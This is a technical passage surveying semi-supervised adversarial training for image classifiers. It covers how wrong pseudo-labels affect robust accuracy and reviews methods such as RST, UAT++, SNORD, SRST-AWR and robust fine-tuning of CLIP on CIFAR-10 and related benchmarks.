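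With about half the pseudo-labels wrong, the student lost less than 10 points but still led by 8.0. Its lead with few errors was therefore under 18 points, and the noise may have removed slightly more than half of it. The 4,000 true labels limited the damage, because when the teacher is wrong on 48% of its 16,000 pictures, only 38% of all the student's labels are wrong.

Ordinary training is much more sensitive to a weak teacher. With the same kind of pseudo-labelling but no attacker, natural accuracy fell by 0.78 points for each additional point of teacher error. At that rate, raising teacher error from 7% to 48% would lower accuracy by about 32 points.

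### Random and systematic errors

If half of the labels are wrong at random, 50% of similar cat pictures are still labelled "cat", and each of the nine other classes gets less than 6%. A student that fits these labels as well as it can still gives "cat" the highest probability. The errors average out, but the student needs more pictures to learn the pattern, an increase that the Gaussian model expresses as $1/\gamma^2$. With ten classes, random errors remove all the information only when they reach 90%, compared with 50% for two classes.

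A teacher's errors depend on the image, so adding more images of the same kind does not average them out. Uesato and colleagues expect an ordinary student trained on a very large unlabelled set to reproduce its teacher, apart from the influence of the 4,000 true labels. This explains why the slope is close to one.

The kind of error made little difference to robust accuracy, however. With about half the labels wrong, the student's lead was only 1.7 points smaller with teacher errors than with random ones. This is probably because a teacher mostly mislabels difficult images, where attacks would often have succeeded anyway, whereas random errors affect easy images just as often.

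### Why the bound is too pessimistic

Suppose the student's adversarial error against the teacher's labels is 44%, about the adversarial risk of the fully supervised CIFAR-10 network in the hidden-label test. If the teacher is wrong on 48% of pictures, adding the two errors gives a bound of 92%, which guarantees a robust accuracy of only 8%. The measured robust accuracy was about 39%, if the baseline was the 32.5% that supervised training reached with 4,000 labels in the main experiment.

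An invented example with 100 pictures shows how the two figures can both be right. The student gives every unaltered picture the same label as its teacher:

| | Attack fails to change the label | Attack changes the label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 39 | 13 | 52 |
| Teacher wrong | 17 | 31 | 48 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The student's adversarial risk is 61%, because the 48 pictures with wrong labels count as errors and the attacker adds 13 more. The bound is higher, at 48 + 44 = 92%, because it counts 31 pictures twice, once for the teacher's mistake and once for the student's instability.

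The bound is even looser when the student corrects its teacher. If the teacher mislabels an image but the student gives the true label throughout the ball, the image adds nothing to adversarial risk. The bound still counts it twice, once as the teacher's error and once as the student's disagreement with the teacher.

#### Testing the smoothness explanation

Uesato and colleagues argue that their smoothness explanation also accounts for the tolerance to pseudo-label errors. UAT-OT is the extreme case because it never uses pseudo-labels, so errors in them cannot affect it.

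Smoothness alone cannot keep robust accuracy level, though, because a picture that the student labels wrongly and stably is still an error. If the student copies more mistakes as its teacher gets worse, robust accuracy can stay level only if those mistakes fall largely on pictures that the attacker could already flip. Such pictures move from boundary risk to natural risk, which leaves adversarial risk unchanged. Alternatively, the student may not copy most of the mistakes. Measuring the natural accuracy of the adversarially trained students at each noise level would help to decide between these explanations, because natural accuracy would fall about as steeply as in ordinary training only if the students copied the mistakes.

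The comparison of fixed and online targets by Carmon and colleagues also suggests that accurate pseudo-labels contribute something beyond smoothness. If pseudo-labels acted only through smoothness, the two kinds of target should have brought similar gains, but the gain from fixed pseudo-labels was more than three times as large.

Very inaccurate pseudo-labels may be worse than none. In the main experiment with 4,000 labels, UAT-OT gained 12.9 points without a teacher, while the student gained 6.3 points from the worst teacher, which was wrong half the time. The comparison is rough because UAT-OT had 32,000 unlabelled images and the student had 16,000.

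### Weaker teachers from fewer labels

Training a teacher on only 500 of 4,000 available labels is unrealistic. Carmon and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which the teacher is weak because labels are scarce. They kept the labels of 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and trained the teacher only on those. The teacher then labelled the rest of CIFAR-10 and 500,000 pictures from Tiny Images. The student trained on the same 550,000 pictures every time, so only the labels changed.

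With 8,000 labels, the student matched the robust accuracy of the published TRADES network, which was trained with all 50,000 labels and no extra images. With 2,000 labels, its robust accuracy was about 2 points lower. Certified accuracy from randomised smoothing also matched the fully supervised baseline at 8,000 labels.

With all 50,000 labels, the same method beat the TRADES network by about 7 points, so cutting the labels to 8,000 removed roughly all of the gain from the unlabelled images. Label quality matters, but the student loses robustness slowly as the number of labels falls.

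UAT++ shows a similar pattern with fewer images. Uesato and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 54.1% with 4,000 labels, 51.9% with 2,000 and 47.7% with 1,000. The result with 1,000 labels is still 15 points higher than supervised training achieved with 4,000 labels.

Carmon and colleagues' student was slightly more accurate than its teacher on unaltered pictures at the smallest label counts, but 6 points less accurate with all the labels. Adversarial training normally lowers natural accuracy, so with few labels the student must have corrected enough of its weak teacher's mistakes to make up for that loss. Wei and colleagues' theorem describes one way a student can correct such mistakes, when the wrongly labelled pictures have many correctly labelled neighbours.

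Carmon and colleagues call their results a crude lower bound because the teacher was trained only on labelled images. A better semi-supervised teacher would make fewer mistakes.

### The case that pseudo-labels are the bottleneck

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, argue that the quality of pseudo-labels is what limits these methods. They kept 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and trained a small network, ResNet10, with many combinations of numbers of pseudo-labelled pictures and label accuracies. More accurate labels raised both natural and robust accuracy, whether the student used TRADES or the adversarial cross-entropy of Mądry and colleagues. Adding pseudo-labelled pictures helped when their labels were accurate but increased the damage when the labels were poor.

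Their criticism is directed at the teacher in RST, which learns only from the labelled pictures and labels everything once. A boundary that separates a few labelled pictures perfectly may cut through the middle of a class, and the unlabelled pictures could reveal this. Zhang, Han and colleagues tried three ways of letting the teacher learn from them:

1. In repeated self-training, the teacher adds its most confident predictions to its own training set. Pseudo-labels improve, but the teacher cannot undo a confident mistake.
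2. In co-training, two networks learn to agree on the unlabelled pictures, and each sees the labelled ones in a different order. One can correct the other as long as they differ, but after about 350 passes through the data they had become almost identical.
3. Deep co-training adds a penalty that keeps the networks apart. Each must resist adversarial examples made for the other, so they cannot both have the same weaknesses.

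In the full method, robust co-training (RCT), one of the two networks from deep co-training labels the unlabelled pictures, and a student then trains on them adversarially as before. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, about 73% of the ordinary teacher's pseudo-labels were correct, compared with 80–90% after deep co-training. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, the figures were about 82% and 89–92%. With deep co-training, pseudo-label accuracy rose as the unlabelled set grew, but the ordinary teacher's did not. RCT students had clearly higher natural and robust accuracy than RST students on both datasets.

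#### How far the two findings conflict

Better pseudo-labels improve robustness in every study, but the studies differ in how much robustness is lost for a given number of wrong labels. Several differences between the experiments may contribute to this.

The share of wrong labels was higher in the bottleneck experiments. A teacher that mislabels 27% of 46,000 pictures makes a quarter of all the training labels wrong, even with the 4,000 true labels included. At 23% teacher error, where Uesato and colleagues' curve was still almost level, 18% of all the training labels were wrong.

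The student's loss also gave more relative weight to agreement with the pseudo-labels, because Zhang, Han and colleagues set the weight of the stability penalty in TRADES to 1, whereas Carmon and colleagues used 6. Wrong labels should therefore do more harm.

Their attacks were also weak. They tested with five and twenty steps of PGD, with step size 0.003, in a ball of radius 0.031. Five steps can change a pixel value by at most 0.015, about half the radius. Accuracy under a weak attack is closer to natural accuracy, which depends most on the teacher. The result with twenty steps is better evidence, though that attack is still much weaker than AutoAttack.

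In the hidden-label test with UAT++, the student came within 1.4 points of full supervision, so perfect pseudo-labels would have added little. The argument that pseudo-labels are the bottleneck therefore applies best to students with few true labels, many pseudo-labels and a loss that weights the pseudo-labels heavily.

### Label noise when every label is right

Even a correctly labelled dataset may contain label noise once an attacker has changed the pictures. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, point out that adversarial training copies the label of $x$ to the perturbed picture $x'$, although the perturbation may have made the right answer less certain. Suppose people would call the original a cat every time, but the perturbed version only 90% of the time. If this happens to every picture, copying the labels is like training with at least 10% of the labels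 wrong.

Let $q$ be the average probability that a picture's assigned label is the true one before the attack. For an attacker who moves each picture a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the true probability of its label fastest, Dong and colleagues prove that the share of wrong labels among $N$ perturbed pictures is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no less than

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{h_{\min}}{\ell} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}h_{\max} - \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

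Here $\ell$ limits how quickly the true probability can change, and $h_{\min}$ and $h_{\max}$ are its smallest and largest curvatures in the ball, both assumed positive. For small $\epsilon$, the first term grows with the radius and with the ambiguity of the pictures. If every picture is unambiguous, $q$ is 1 and the bound gives no noise. The theorem therefore doesn't show that clearly recognisable photographs become noisy at 8/255.

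Dong and colleagues use this noise to explain robust overfitting. In one experiment, they used an adversarially trained network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained another network on these fixed images with standard training. The second network clearly overfitted when the perturbation radius was 16/255, but not when it was trained on the original images or on images with Gaussian noise as large as 80/255. The overfitting therefore requires perturbations that work against the labels, not just any change to the images.

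They also found that overfitting disappeared at small radii and on images that an ensemble of networks classified with high confidence. When they trained a large network for more than 1,000 passes, its robust test error rose and then fell again. Earlier researchers had seen this pattern in ordinary training, often on data with many wrong labels.

The finding about confident pictures may help explain why Carmon and colleagues' student did not overfit. They favoured confidently classified pictures when selecting from Tiny Images, so many were probably unambiguous. The student also made only about ten passes through them, so it had less opportunity to memorise wrong labels.

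#### Hard and soft labels

Dong and colleagues propose replacing the copied label with the probabilities that an adversarially trained network gives to the perturbed picture, mixed with the original label. Their method sets the mixture and the sharpness of the probabilities automatically, and they report consistent improvements across datasets and architectures.

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested label smoothing, a simpler kind of soft label that takes some probability away from the assigned class and spreads it evenly over all classes. Smoothing the pseudo-labels of Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 images, while keeping the CIFAR-10 labels hard, reduced robust accuracy. The size of the reduction had no clear relation to the amount of smoothing.

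For a given perturbed picture, label smoothing has the same average effect on the cross-entropy as replacing a share of the labels, equal to the smoothing weight, with random classes. It applies the same doubt to every pseudo-label, whether right or wrong. The probabilities in Dong and colleagues' method vary by picture, so an ambiguous cat can get a less confident label than an obvious one.

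## Training with very few labels or none

RST and UAT++ get their pseudo-labels from a teacher trained only on the labelled pictures. A few thousand CIFAR-10 labels are enough to train this teacher. Wu, Su and colleagues (2024) tested UAT++ with fewer labels in *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation*. They reimplemented it on a small network, ResNet-18, and attacked it with AutoAttack at 8/255. The student's robust accuracy was 46.1% with 4,500 labels, 42.7% with 2,250, 27.2% with 450 and 11.3% with 45. A classifier that gives every picture the same label scores 10%, so the student with 45 labels had almost no robustness. Its natural accuracy was only 24.9%.

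The original method may decline less steeply. Uesato and colleagues reported 51.9% under twenty steps of PGD with 2,000 labels, while the reimplementation reached 45.8% under a twenty-step attack with 2,250. The two groups used different networks, which may explain part of the difference.

### Teachers that learn from unlabelled pictures

The most direct repair is to let the teacher learn from the unlabelled pictures too. Recent methods mostly use FixMatch, which Sohn and colleagues published in 2020 for ordinary classification. It trains on labelled pictures with cross-entropy and treats each unlabelled picture as follows:

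1. Make a weakly altered copy, for example by shifting or flipping the picture, and a strongly altered copy.
2. Classify the weakly altered copy with the current network.
3. If the highest class probability is above a threshold, such as 0.95, train the network to give the strongly altered copy the same label. Otherwise ignore the picture for now.

Like virtual adversarial training, FixMatch trains a network to keep its predictions constant when the input changes. But the changes are ordinary edits, not ones chosen by an attacker, so the network does not become robust. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (Ye, Kannan and Prasanna, 2024) reports that a FixMatch network trained with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels had 95.1% natural accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Such a network is still a good teacher, because its natural accuracy is close to the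 96.0% of Carmon and colleagues' ordinary teacher, which used all 50,000 labels and a wider network.

A better teacher helps more when there are fewer labels. With 4,000 labels, Yang, Kong and Kim raised the robust accuracy of RST from 46.7% to 49.3% by using a better teacher (*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization*). With 450 labels, robust accuracy rose from 31.7% to 48.7% when Wu and colleagues replaced an ordinary teacher with FixMatch and changed nothing else.

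In FixMatch, as in older self-training methods, a confident mistake on the weakly altered copy becomes a training label. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, more than 40% of FixMatch's pseudo-labels were still wrong when 5% of the pictures had labels.

### A weighted stability penalty

Yang and colleagues also changed the student's loss. Their starting point was the smoothness term, which counts every unstable picture in full, even if the classifier was wrong before the attack. Let $z$ be a point in $B_\epsilon(x)$ where the prediction differs from $f(x)$, if there is one. They proved two bounds:

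$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) \le R_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq f(z)]\cdot\Pr(y\neq f(z)\mid x)\right],$$

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) \le R_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq f(z)]\cdot\Pr(y=f(x)\mid x)\right].$$

Both bounds are at least as tight as the smoothness bound, because they weight each unstable picture by a probability instead of by 1. The last bound is an equality, because its second term is the boundary risk, the probability that a picture is unstable and the classifier labels it correctly. In the earlier example with 1,000 pictures, it gives the exact adversarial risk of 40%, while the smoothness bound gives 46%. The other bound depends on how the attack changes the classifier's labels for the 60 pictures that are both misclassified and unstable. If 20 of them change to the correct label, that bound is 44%.

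Yang and colleagues point out that the second terms do not depend on labels. They do depend on the unknown $\Pr(y \mid x)$, which the teacher has to estimate, so the labels still matter, but only through the teacher.

Let $q(x)$ be the teacher's list of class probabilities and $p(x)$ the student's. The two bounds motivate a weight for each unlabelled picture,

$$w(x) = \tfrac12\, q(x)\cdot p(x) + \tfrac12\left(1 - q(x)\cdot p(x')\right),$$

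where $x'$ is the perturbed picture that PGD found and the dot stands for the sum of products over the classes. The weight is high when the student agrees with the teacher on the unaltered picture and the attack destroys that agreement.

Suppose the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. If the student gives "cat" 0.9 and the attack lowers this to 0.4, the weight is 0.70. If the student gives "cat" only 0.1 and the attack raises this to 0.6, the weight is 0.30. In the second case, a full-strength penalty would pull the student back towards its original prediction, which is probably wrong. TRADES has this flaw. MART needs true labels to avoid it, whereas the new weight uses the teacher's probabilities.

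The full method, SRST-AWR, minimises

$$\text{CE}_{\text{labelled}} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}\,\text{KL}(q(x), p(x)) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}\left[w(x)\,\text{KL}(p(x), p(x'))\right].$$

The cross-entropy on labelled pictures uses slightly smoothed labels. The middle term trains the student to match the teacher's full list of probabilities, so the pseudo-labels are soft. A temperature of 1.2 flattens both lists a little before the comparison. The stability penalty uses only unlabelled pictures. Yang and colleagues mostly used $\gamma = 4$ and $\lambda = 20$, with a FixMatch teacher.

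With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the student reached 84.6% natural accuracy and 51.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy fell to 49.3% with an ordinary supervised teacher and to 50.0% with hard pseudo-labels, so the choice of teacher and the type of pseudo-label both contributed.

The weight mattered most when labels were very scarce. With 500 labels, robust accuracy was 50.8% with the weight and 43.9% with $w(x)$ set to 1 for every picture. Since $w(x)$ never exceeds 1, removing it also strengthens the average penalty, which could explain part of the difference. At 4,000 labels, though, the weighted version gave a better trade-off between natural and robust accuracy over the range of $\lambda$ that Yang and colleagues tried.

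The paper compares the method with TRADES trained on all 50,000 labels, which had the same robust accuracy, 51.7%, and slightly lower natural accuracy, 83.9%. A fairer comparison is with the paper's own weighted loss trained on all the labels, which reached 87.0% natural and 52.0% robust accuracy. Relative to that, hiding 92% of the labels lowered natural accuracy by 2.4 points and robust accuracy by about a quarter of a point.

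It is unclear whether the final weights were chosen using the test set or a validation set, because the paper names each in a different place. Using the test set would make the accuracies slightly too high.

#### An ensemble that AutoAttack broke

Results for ARMOURED, an earlier method for small label budgets, depend heavily on the choice of attack. The method selects pseudo-labels with an ensemble of networks and rewards diversity among the networks. Its published CIFAR-10 accuracy was 55.1% under seven steps of PGD but 35.2% under AutoAttack. Yang and colleagues trained SRST-AWR on the same network design and got 52.4% under PGD and 47.4% under AutoAttack. They attribute ARMOURED's lead under PGD and 12-point deficit under AutoAttack to gradient masking. On SVHN at 4/255, ARMOURED's accuracy dropped from 62.1% to 23.4%.

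### Perturbations of different strengths

Ye and colleagues changed the adversarial examples and left the outer loss largely as it was. A perturbation of 8/255 moves some images just across the decision boundary and others far beyond it. Their method, SSAT-MBI, shortens the perturbations that go too far.

For a picture with label probabilities $q$, let $s(x')$ be the student's class probabilities at the perturbed picture, after a temperature adjustment. The margin is

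$$d(x') = \max_k s_k(x') - q\cdot s(x').$$

If the picture has a true label, $q$ puts all its weight on that class. The margin is then zero while the true class has the highest probability, and it grows as a wrong class overtakes it. The algorithm works in three steps:

1. Run PGD as usual to find $x^{\text{pgd}}$.
2. Consider the points $x' = a\,x^{\text{pgd}} + (1-a)\,x$ on the line between the original picture and the PGD result, with $a$ from 0 to 1.
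3. Use a binary search to find the largest $a$ for which the margin stays below a threshold.

The search needs only a few forward passes and no further gradients. It assumes that the margin grows steadily along the line. Ye and colleagues checked this on random training images and found that it generally does.

With soft pseudo-labels, the margin also makes the perturbation weaker when the teacher is uncertain. If the teacher gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, while the student gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, they agree on the label but the margin is already 0.24. The search therefore reaches its threshold earlier. This is sensible for ambiguous pictures, whose labels are the least reliable.

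The loss penalises instability at both the shortened perturbation and the full one. The shortened one helps natural accuracy and robustness to PGD, and robustness to AutoAttack benefits from the full one. Ye and colleagues also vary the maximum radius during training. In their best schedule, the radius grows from zero to 10/255 by epoch 70 and then returns to 8/255.

The two papers can be compared on CIFAR-10, because both used 4,000 labels, a Wide ResNet 28-5 and AutoAttack at 8/255. Each pair of numbers gives natural and robust accuracy:

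| Method | Teacher | Yang and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RST | Ordinary | 79.77% / 46.69% | – |
| UAT++ | Ordinary | 79.84% / 46.53% | – |
| RST | FixMatch | 83.41% / 49.32% | 82.65% / 50.68% |
| UAT++ | FixMatch | 84.49% / 48.46% | 84.51% / 49.33% |
| SRST-AWR | FixMatch | 84.56% / 51.72% | 84.21% / 51.67% |
| SSAT-MBI | FixMatch | – | 83.31% / 51.21% |
| SSAT-MBI with the weight $w(x)$ | FixMatch | – | 84.61% / 52.00% |

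Margin-based interpolation and the radius schedule together add 0.53 points to RST and 0.33 points to SRST-AWR. These gains are larger than the variation between repeated runs, but the two groups' versions of RST with a FixMatch teacher differ by 1.36 points. Implementation details therefore matter more here than the new adversarial examples. In the ablation, interpolation alone added 0.22 points, but interpolation with a schedule that rises linearly to 8/255 lowered robust accuracy by 0.14 points.

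On SVHN with 1,000 labels, the interpolation seems to raise SRST-AWR's accuracy by 8.2 points, from 45.0% to 53.2%. Most of this gain comes from an unstable baseline, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.2 points over three runs. Yang and colleagues had reported 50.8% for SRST-AWR without the interpolation, which would reduce the gain to 2.4 points.

### Four or five labels per class

SNORD, the method of Wu and colleagues, is not in the table because it uses the smaller ResNet-18 and different numbers of labels. It again uses a FixMatch network as the teacher, and makes two further changes to deal with the mistakes that remain in the pseudo-labels.

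In the first, *noise-aware rectification*, the student learns from a mixture of the teacher's probabilities $q(x)$ and a single class:

$$\hat y = \lambda\, q(x) + (1-\lambda)\, e, \qquad \lambda = \tfrac12.$$

$e$ puts all its weight on one class, which is the true class for a labelled picture and a class drawn at random according to $q(x)$ for an unlabelled one. If the teacher gives an unlabelled picture 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", then 70% of the time the target is 0.85 for "cat" and 0.15 for "dog". The other 30% of the time, it is 0.35 for "cat" and 0.65 for "dog".

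Wu and colleagues describe this as a way to sharpen the labels. The target of 0.85 and 0.15 is sharper than the teacher's 0.7 and 0.3, but the average target over the random draw is still exactly 0.7 and 0.3. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so for given weights the student's expected loss on an unlabelled picture does not depend on $\lambda$, and the mixture only adds randomness to the updates. Always choosing the teacher's top class would sharpen the average target to 0.85 and 0.15, but Wu and colleagues found that this worked less well than the random draw.

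The second change, *online robust distillation*, continues training the teacher while the student trains. On CIFAR-10, the student starts after the teacher's 128th epoch and receives new targets after every five further teacher epochs. The targets change, as in UAT-OT, but they come from a separate, accurate teacher instead of the student. The student minimises the TRADES loss with $\beta = 6$.

In the ablation with 450 CIFAR-10 labels, the FixMatch teacher raised robust accuracy by 17.0 points, from 31.7% to 48.7%. The other two changes together brought it to 49.5%. On CIFAR-100 with 5% of the labels, the teacher accounted for 8.3 of the 9.0 points gained. Wu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the quality of the pseudo-labels and the handling of noisy training data, though pseudo-label quality mattered far more in these ablations.

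#### What 0.1% of the labels means

Wu and colleagues' main claim is that SNORD reaches 90% of the robust accuracy of fully supervised TRADES with less than 0.1% of the labels on CIFAR-10, 2% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They trained on 45,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR pictures, so 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 labels is 45, or four or five per class, and 2% of the CIFAR-100 labels is nine per class. TinyImageNet has 500 training pictures per class, so 10% is 50 per class.

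The TinyImageNet figure slightly overstates SNORD's performance. SNORD reached 15.26% robust accuracy, which is 88% of the 17.35% that TRADES reached. With 20% of the labels, SNORD reached 16.70%, or 96% of the TRADES result.

ADR, a newer supervised method that Wu and colleagues list for the same comparison, is a stronger reference than TRADES. Its robust accuracy is 50.4% on CIFAR-10, 26.9% on CIFAR-100 and 19.5% on TinyImageNet. SNORD reaches 94%, 84% and 78% of these accuracies at the three label budgets.

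The label count leaves out the validation set. Wu and colleagues chose each student's final weights by its robust accuracy on held-out labelled pictures. For CIFAR-10 there were 5,000 of these, more than a hundred times the 45 in the training loss. They also used labels to draw the same number of pictures from each class. Someone with only 45 labels could do neither. Stopping at a fixed epoch would require no validation labels, but robust overfitting makes the choice of epoch important.

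The results with 45 labels may also depend on which pictures are labelled. Wu and colleagues ran each setting once, except for the experiments with 5% of the labels (2,250 pictures), where the two runs on CIFAR-10 differed by 0.04 points. One unusual picture matters much more with 45 labels than with 2,250, because it could be a quarter of the teacher's labelled examples of a class.

On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of labels from 90 to 4,500 raised the student's natural accuracy from 76.8% to 82.7% but hardly changed its robust accuracy, which went from 49.7% to 49.1%. Natural risk therefore fell by 5.9 points, and because robust risk is exactly the sum of natural and boundary risk, boundary risk rose by 6.5 points.

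### Ranking pictures instead of guessing labels

All of these repairs still guess a label for each unlabelled picture. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training without Guessing Labels*, Wu, Vazelhes and Gu (2023) argue that biased guesses inevitably harm the model. They avoid guessing labels by maximising the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For two classes, this is the probability that a score $s$ ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

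Unlabelled data can help to estimate the AUC without anyone knowing which examples are positive. *Quadruply Stochastic Gradients for Large Scale Nonlinear Semi-Supervised AUC Optimization* (2019) sets out the idea for ordinary learning and credits it to Xie and Li. Let a share $\pi$ of the unlabelled examples be positive, and let $R_{PN}$ be the probability of a wrong ranking, counting a tie as half. First treat all unlabelled examples as negative and compare them with labelled positives. A share $\pi$ of these comparisons is between two positives, where either order is equally likely, so

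$$R_{PU} = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)R_{PN}.$$

Now treat all of them as positive and compare them with labelled negatives:

$$R_{NU} = \pi R_{PN} + \frac{1-\pi}{2}.$$

Adding the two equations removes $\pi$:

$$R_{PU} + R_{NU} = R_{PN} + \tfrac12.$$

One can therefore minimise the ranking error without labelling the unlabelled examples or even estimating $\pi$. If the true ranking error is 10% and 30% of the unlabelled examples are positive, $R_{PU}$ is 22% and $R_{NU}$ is 38%, for a total of 60%.

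The cancellation is no longer exact if an attacker lowers the score of every example treated as positive and raises the score of every example treated as negative, because two examples of the same class then count as wrongly ranked more than half the time. The sum minus ½ becomes an upper bound on the adversarial ranking error. The gap between the bound and the error measures how often small perturbations can reverse the order of two examples from the same class and, like the smoothness term, involves no comparison between classes.

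The resulting min-max problem uses positive, negative and unlabelled examples at each update. Wu, Vazelhes and Gu also turn it into a plain minimisation for kernel methods, which classify using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. They report faster training and better accuracy under several attacks. The method still requires labelled examples of both classes, and a good ranking does not by itself determine the threshold between them.

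### Contrastive pre-training

Another approach postpones the labels. A network first learns robust *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that it computes just before the final classification layer, and only then learns what the classes are called. Contrastive learning does this without any class labels. It makes two altered copies of each picture, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and trains the network $h$ to recognise that they belong together:

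$$L(x_1,x_2) = -\log\frac{\exp\big(h(x_1)\cdot h(x_2)/T\big)}{\sum_{v}\exp\big(h(x_1)\cdot h(v)/T\big)}.$$

The sum runs over $x_2$ and copies of other pictures, the embeddings have length 1, and $T$ is a temperature. The loss is small when the matching copy is much closer than the others.

In 2020, Kim, Tack and Hwang, and separately Jiang and colleagues, combined this loss with an adversarial attack. PGD searches for a perturbation that makes the loss as large as possible, so that the network no longer identifies the matching copy. Training then makes the loss small on the perturbed picture. As in virtual adversarial training, neither the attack nor the loss uses class labels.

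The other pictures in the sum prevent the collapse that Uesato and colleagues saw in some of their runs with online targets. A network that gives every picture the same embedding is perfectly stable, but it cannot pick out the match. With 100 candidates, its loss is $\log 100$, or 4.6, the same as random guessing.

Contrastive learning can also be part of training with pseudo-labels. An attack on the class scores alone may miss some fragile image features because they do not affect the scores at that moment, and the network can then keep relying on them. An attack that disturbs the embedding more completely should leave fewer such features connected to a label.

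After pre-training, the network needs labels to learn the classes. Wu and colleagues tested two pre-trained networks on CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues' ACL and a later version, DynACL++, and fine-tuned both with a few steps of RST. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18:

| Labels | UAT++ | ACL | DynACL++ | SNORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 11.25% | 31.04% | 44.27% | 47.12% |
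| 90 | 17.93% | 41.89% | 44.46% | 49.74% |
| 225 | 22.29% | 45.26% | 45.49% | 49.48% |
| 450 | 27.16% | 46.18% | 46.95% | 49.47% |
| 2,250 | 42.69% | 47.11% | 48.01% | 49.29% |
| 4,500 | 46.11% | 47.14% | 48.56% | 49.14% |

DynACL++ is 33 points more robust than UAT++ with 45 labels, but the difference falls to 2.5 points with 4,500. So, as the smoothness argument would suggest, most of the robustness does not have to come from labels. But SNORD does slightly better still without pre-training, so accurate pseudo-labels can produce the same stability in a single adversarial run. On CIFAR, SNORD takes roughly 32 hours to train and the pre-trained methods take 32 to 33.

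Combining the two approaches can help when the pseudo-labels are good. With 450 CIFAR-10 labels, starting SNORD's student from DynACL++ weights raised robust accuracy from 49.5% to 50.4%. On CIFAR-100 with 5% of the labels, where more than 40% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, robust accuracy barely changed, from 23.4% to 23.2%.

### Embeddings as fixed targets

A large pre-trained model can supply useful training targets even if no pictures have been labelled for the task. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them on captioned pictures so that a picture and a matching text get similar embeddings. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's embedding with those of short texts such as "a photo of a cat" and chooses the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples of the classes.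 However, the ordinary CLIP encoder is as vulnerable to small perturbations as other networks trained without adversarial examples.

Schlarmann and colleagues proposed in 2024 to make the image encoder robust by unsupervised adversarial fine-tuning. Let $\phi_0$ be the original encoder, which stays frozen, and $\phi$ a copy that continues to train. The objective is

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\left\|\phi(x') - \phi_0(x)\right\|^2\right].$$

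This has the same structure as UAT-FT, with $\phi_0$ as the teacher and $\phi$ as the student, except that the fixed target is an embedding instead of a class and the loss is squared distance instead of cross-entropy. The method doesn't need to compare pictures with each other, because a student that gave every picture the same embedding would be far from most of its targets.

Let $\ell(x)$ be the maximum for one picture. Since $x$ lies in its own ball, the new embedding of the unaltered picture is within $\sqrt{\ell(x)}$ of the old one. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation within the ball can move the new embedding by at most $2\sqrt{\ell(x)}$. When $\ell(x)$ is small, the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, so a system built on the original encoder, such as a chatbot that accepts pictures, can use the new encoder without retraining.

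For zero-shot classification, the distance can be turned into a guarantee about labels. Let $t_a$ be the text embedding of the class that the original encoder chooses and $t_b$ that of another class, both of length 1. The student gives the same answer at every point of the ball if, for every other class $b$,

$$\sqrt{\ell(x)} < \frac{\phi_0(x)\cdot(t_a - t_b)}{\|t_a - t_b\|}.$$

The right side is the distance from the original embedding to the boundary between the two classes. Suppose $\phi_0(x)$ has length 10, its cosine similarity is 0.28 to "cat" and 0.22 to "dog", and the two text embeddings are 0.6 apart. The distance is 1.0, so a loss below 1.0 rules out a change in prediction from "cat" to "dog". If PGD replaces the exact maximum, this is only an estimate, not a guarantee.

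The bound for a teacher's labels still applies, with the original zero-shot classifier as the teacher. If CLIP recognises a class poorly, the fine-tuned student usually will too, because it learns to give CLIP's answers more reliably.

The objective has no separate term for unaltered pictures, so natural accuracy can fall. If the encoder cannot fit the whole ball exactly, it can lower the worst distance by moving the embedding of $x$ itself away from $\phi_0(x)$. A larger training radius makes this worse. The drop in accuracy depends on how close the pictures are to a decision boundary. When classes have very similar texts, such as two breeds of dog, even a small move in the embedding can change the prediction.

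## Collected unlabelled data: relevance, quantity and tampering

Tiny Images contains about 79 million pictures, few of which show the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Its builders entered about 75,000 words into image search engines and shrank the results to 32 by 32 pixels. The benefit of such a collection depends on how well researchers can pick out the useful pictures. Two groups each selected about 500,000 pictures from Tiny Images, and one group's network became more robust while the other's became less robust.

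### Selecting pictures from Tiny Images

Carmon and colleagues ignored the search words, which turned out to be a weak guide to what a picture shows, and relied on their eleven-class classifier instead. The random pictures used as examples of its extra class all had search words that never occur in CIFAR-10. On a test set with equal numbers of CIFAR-10 and other pictures, the classifier told the two apart with 93.8% accuracy.

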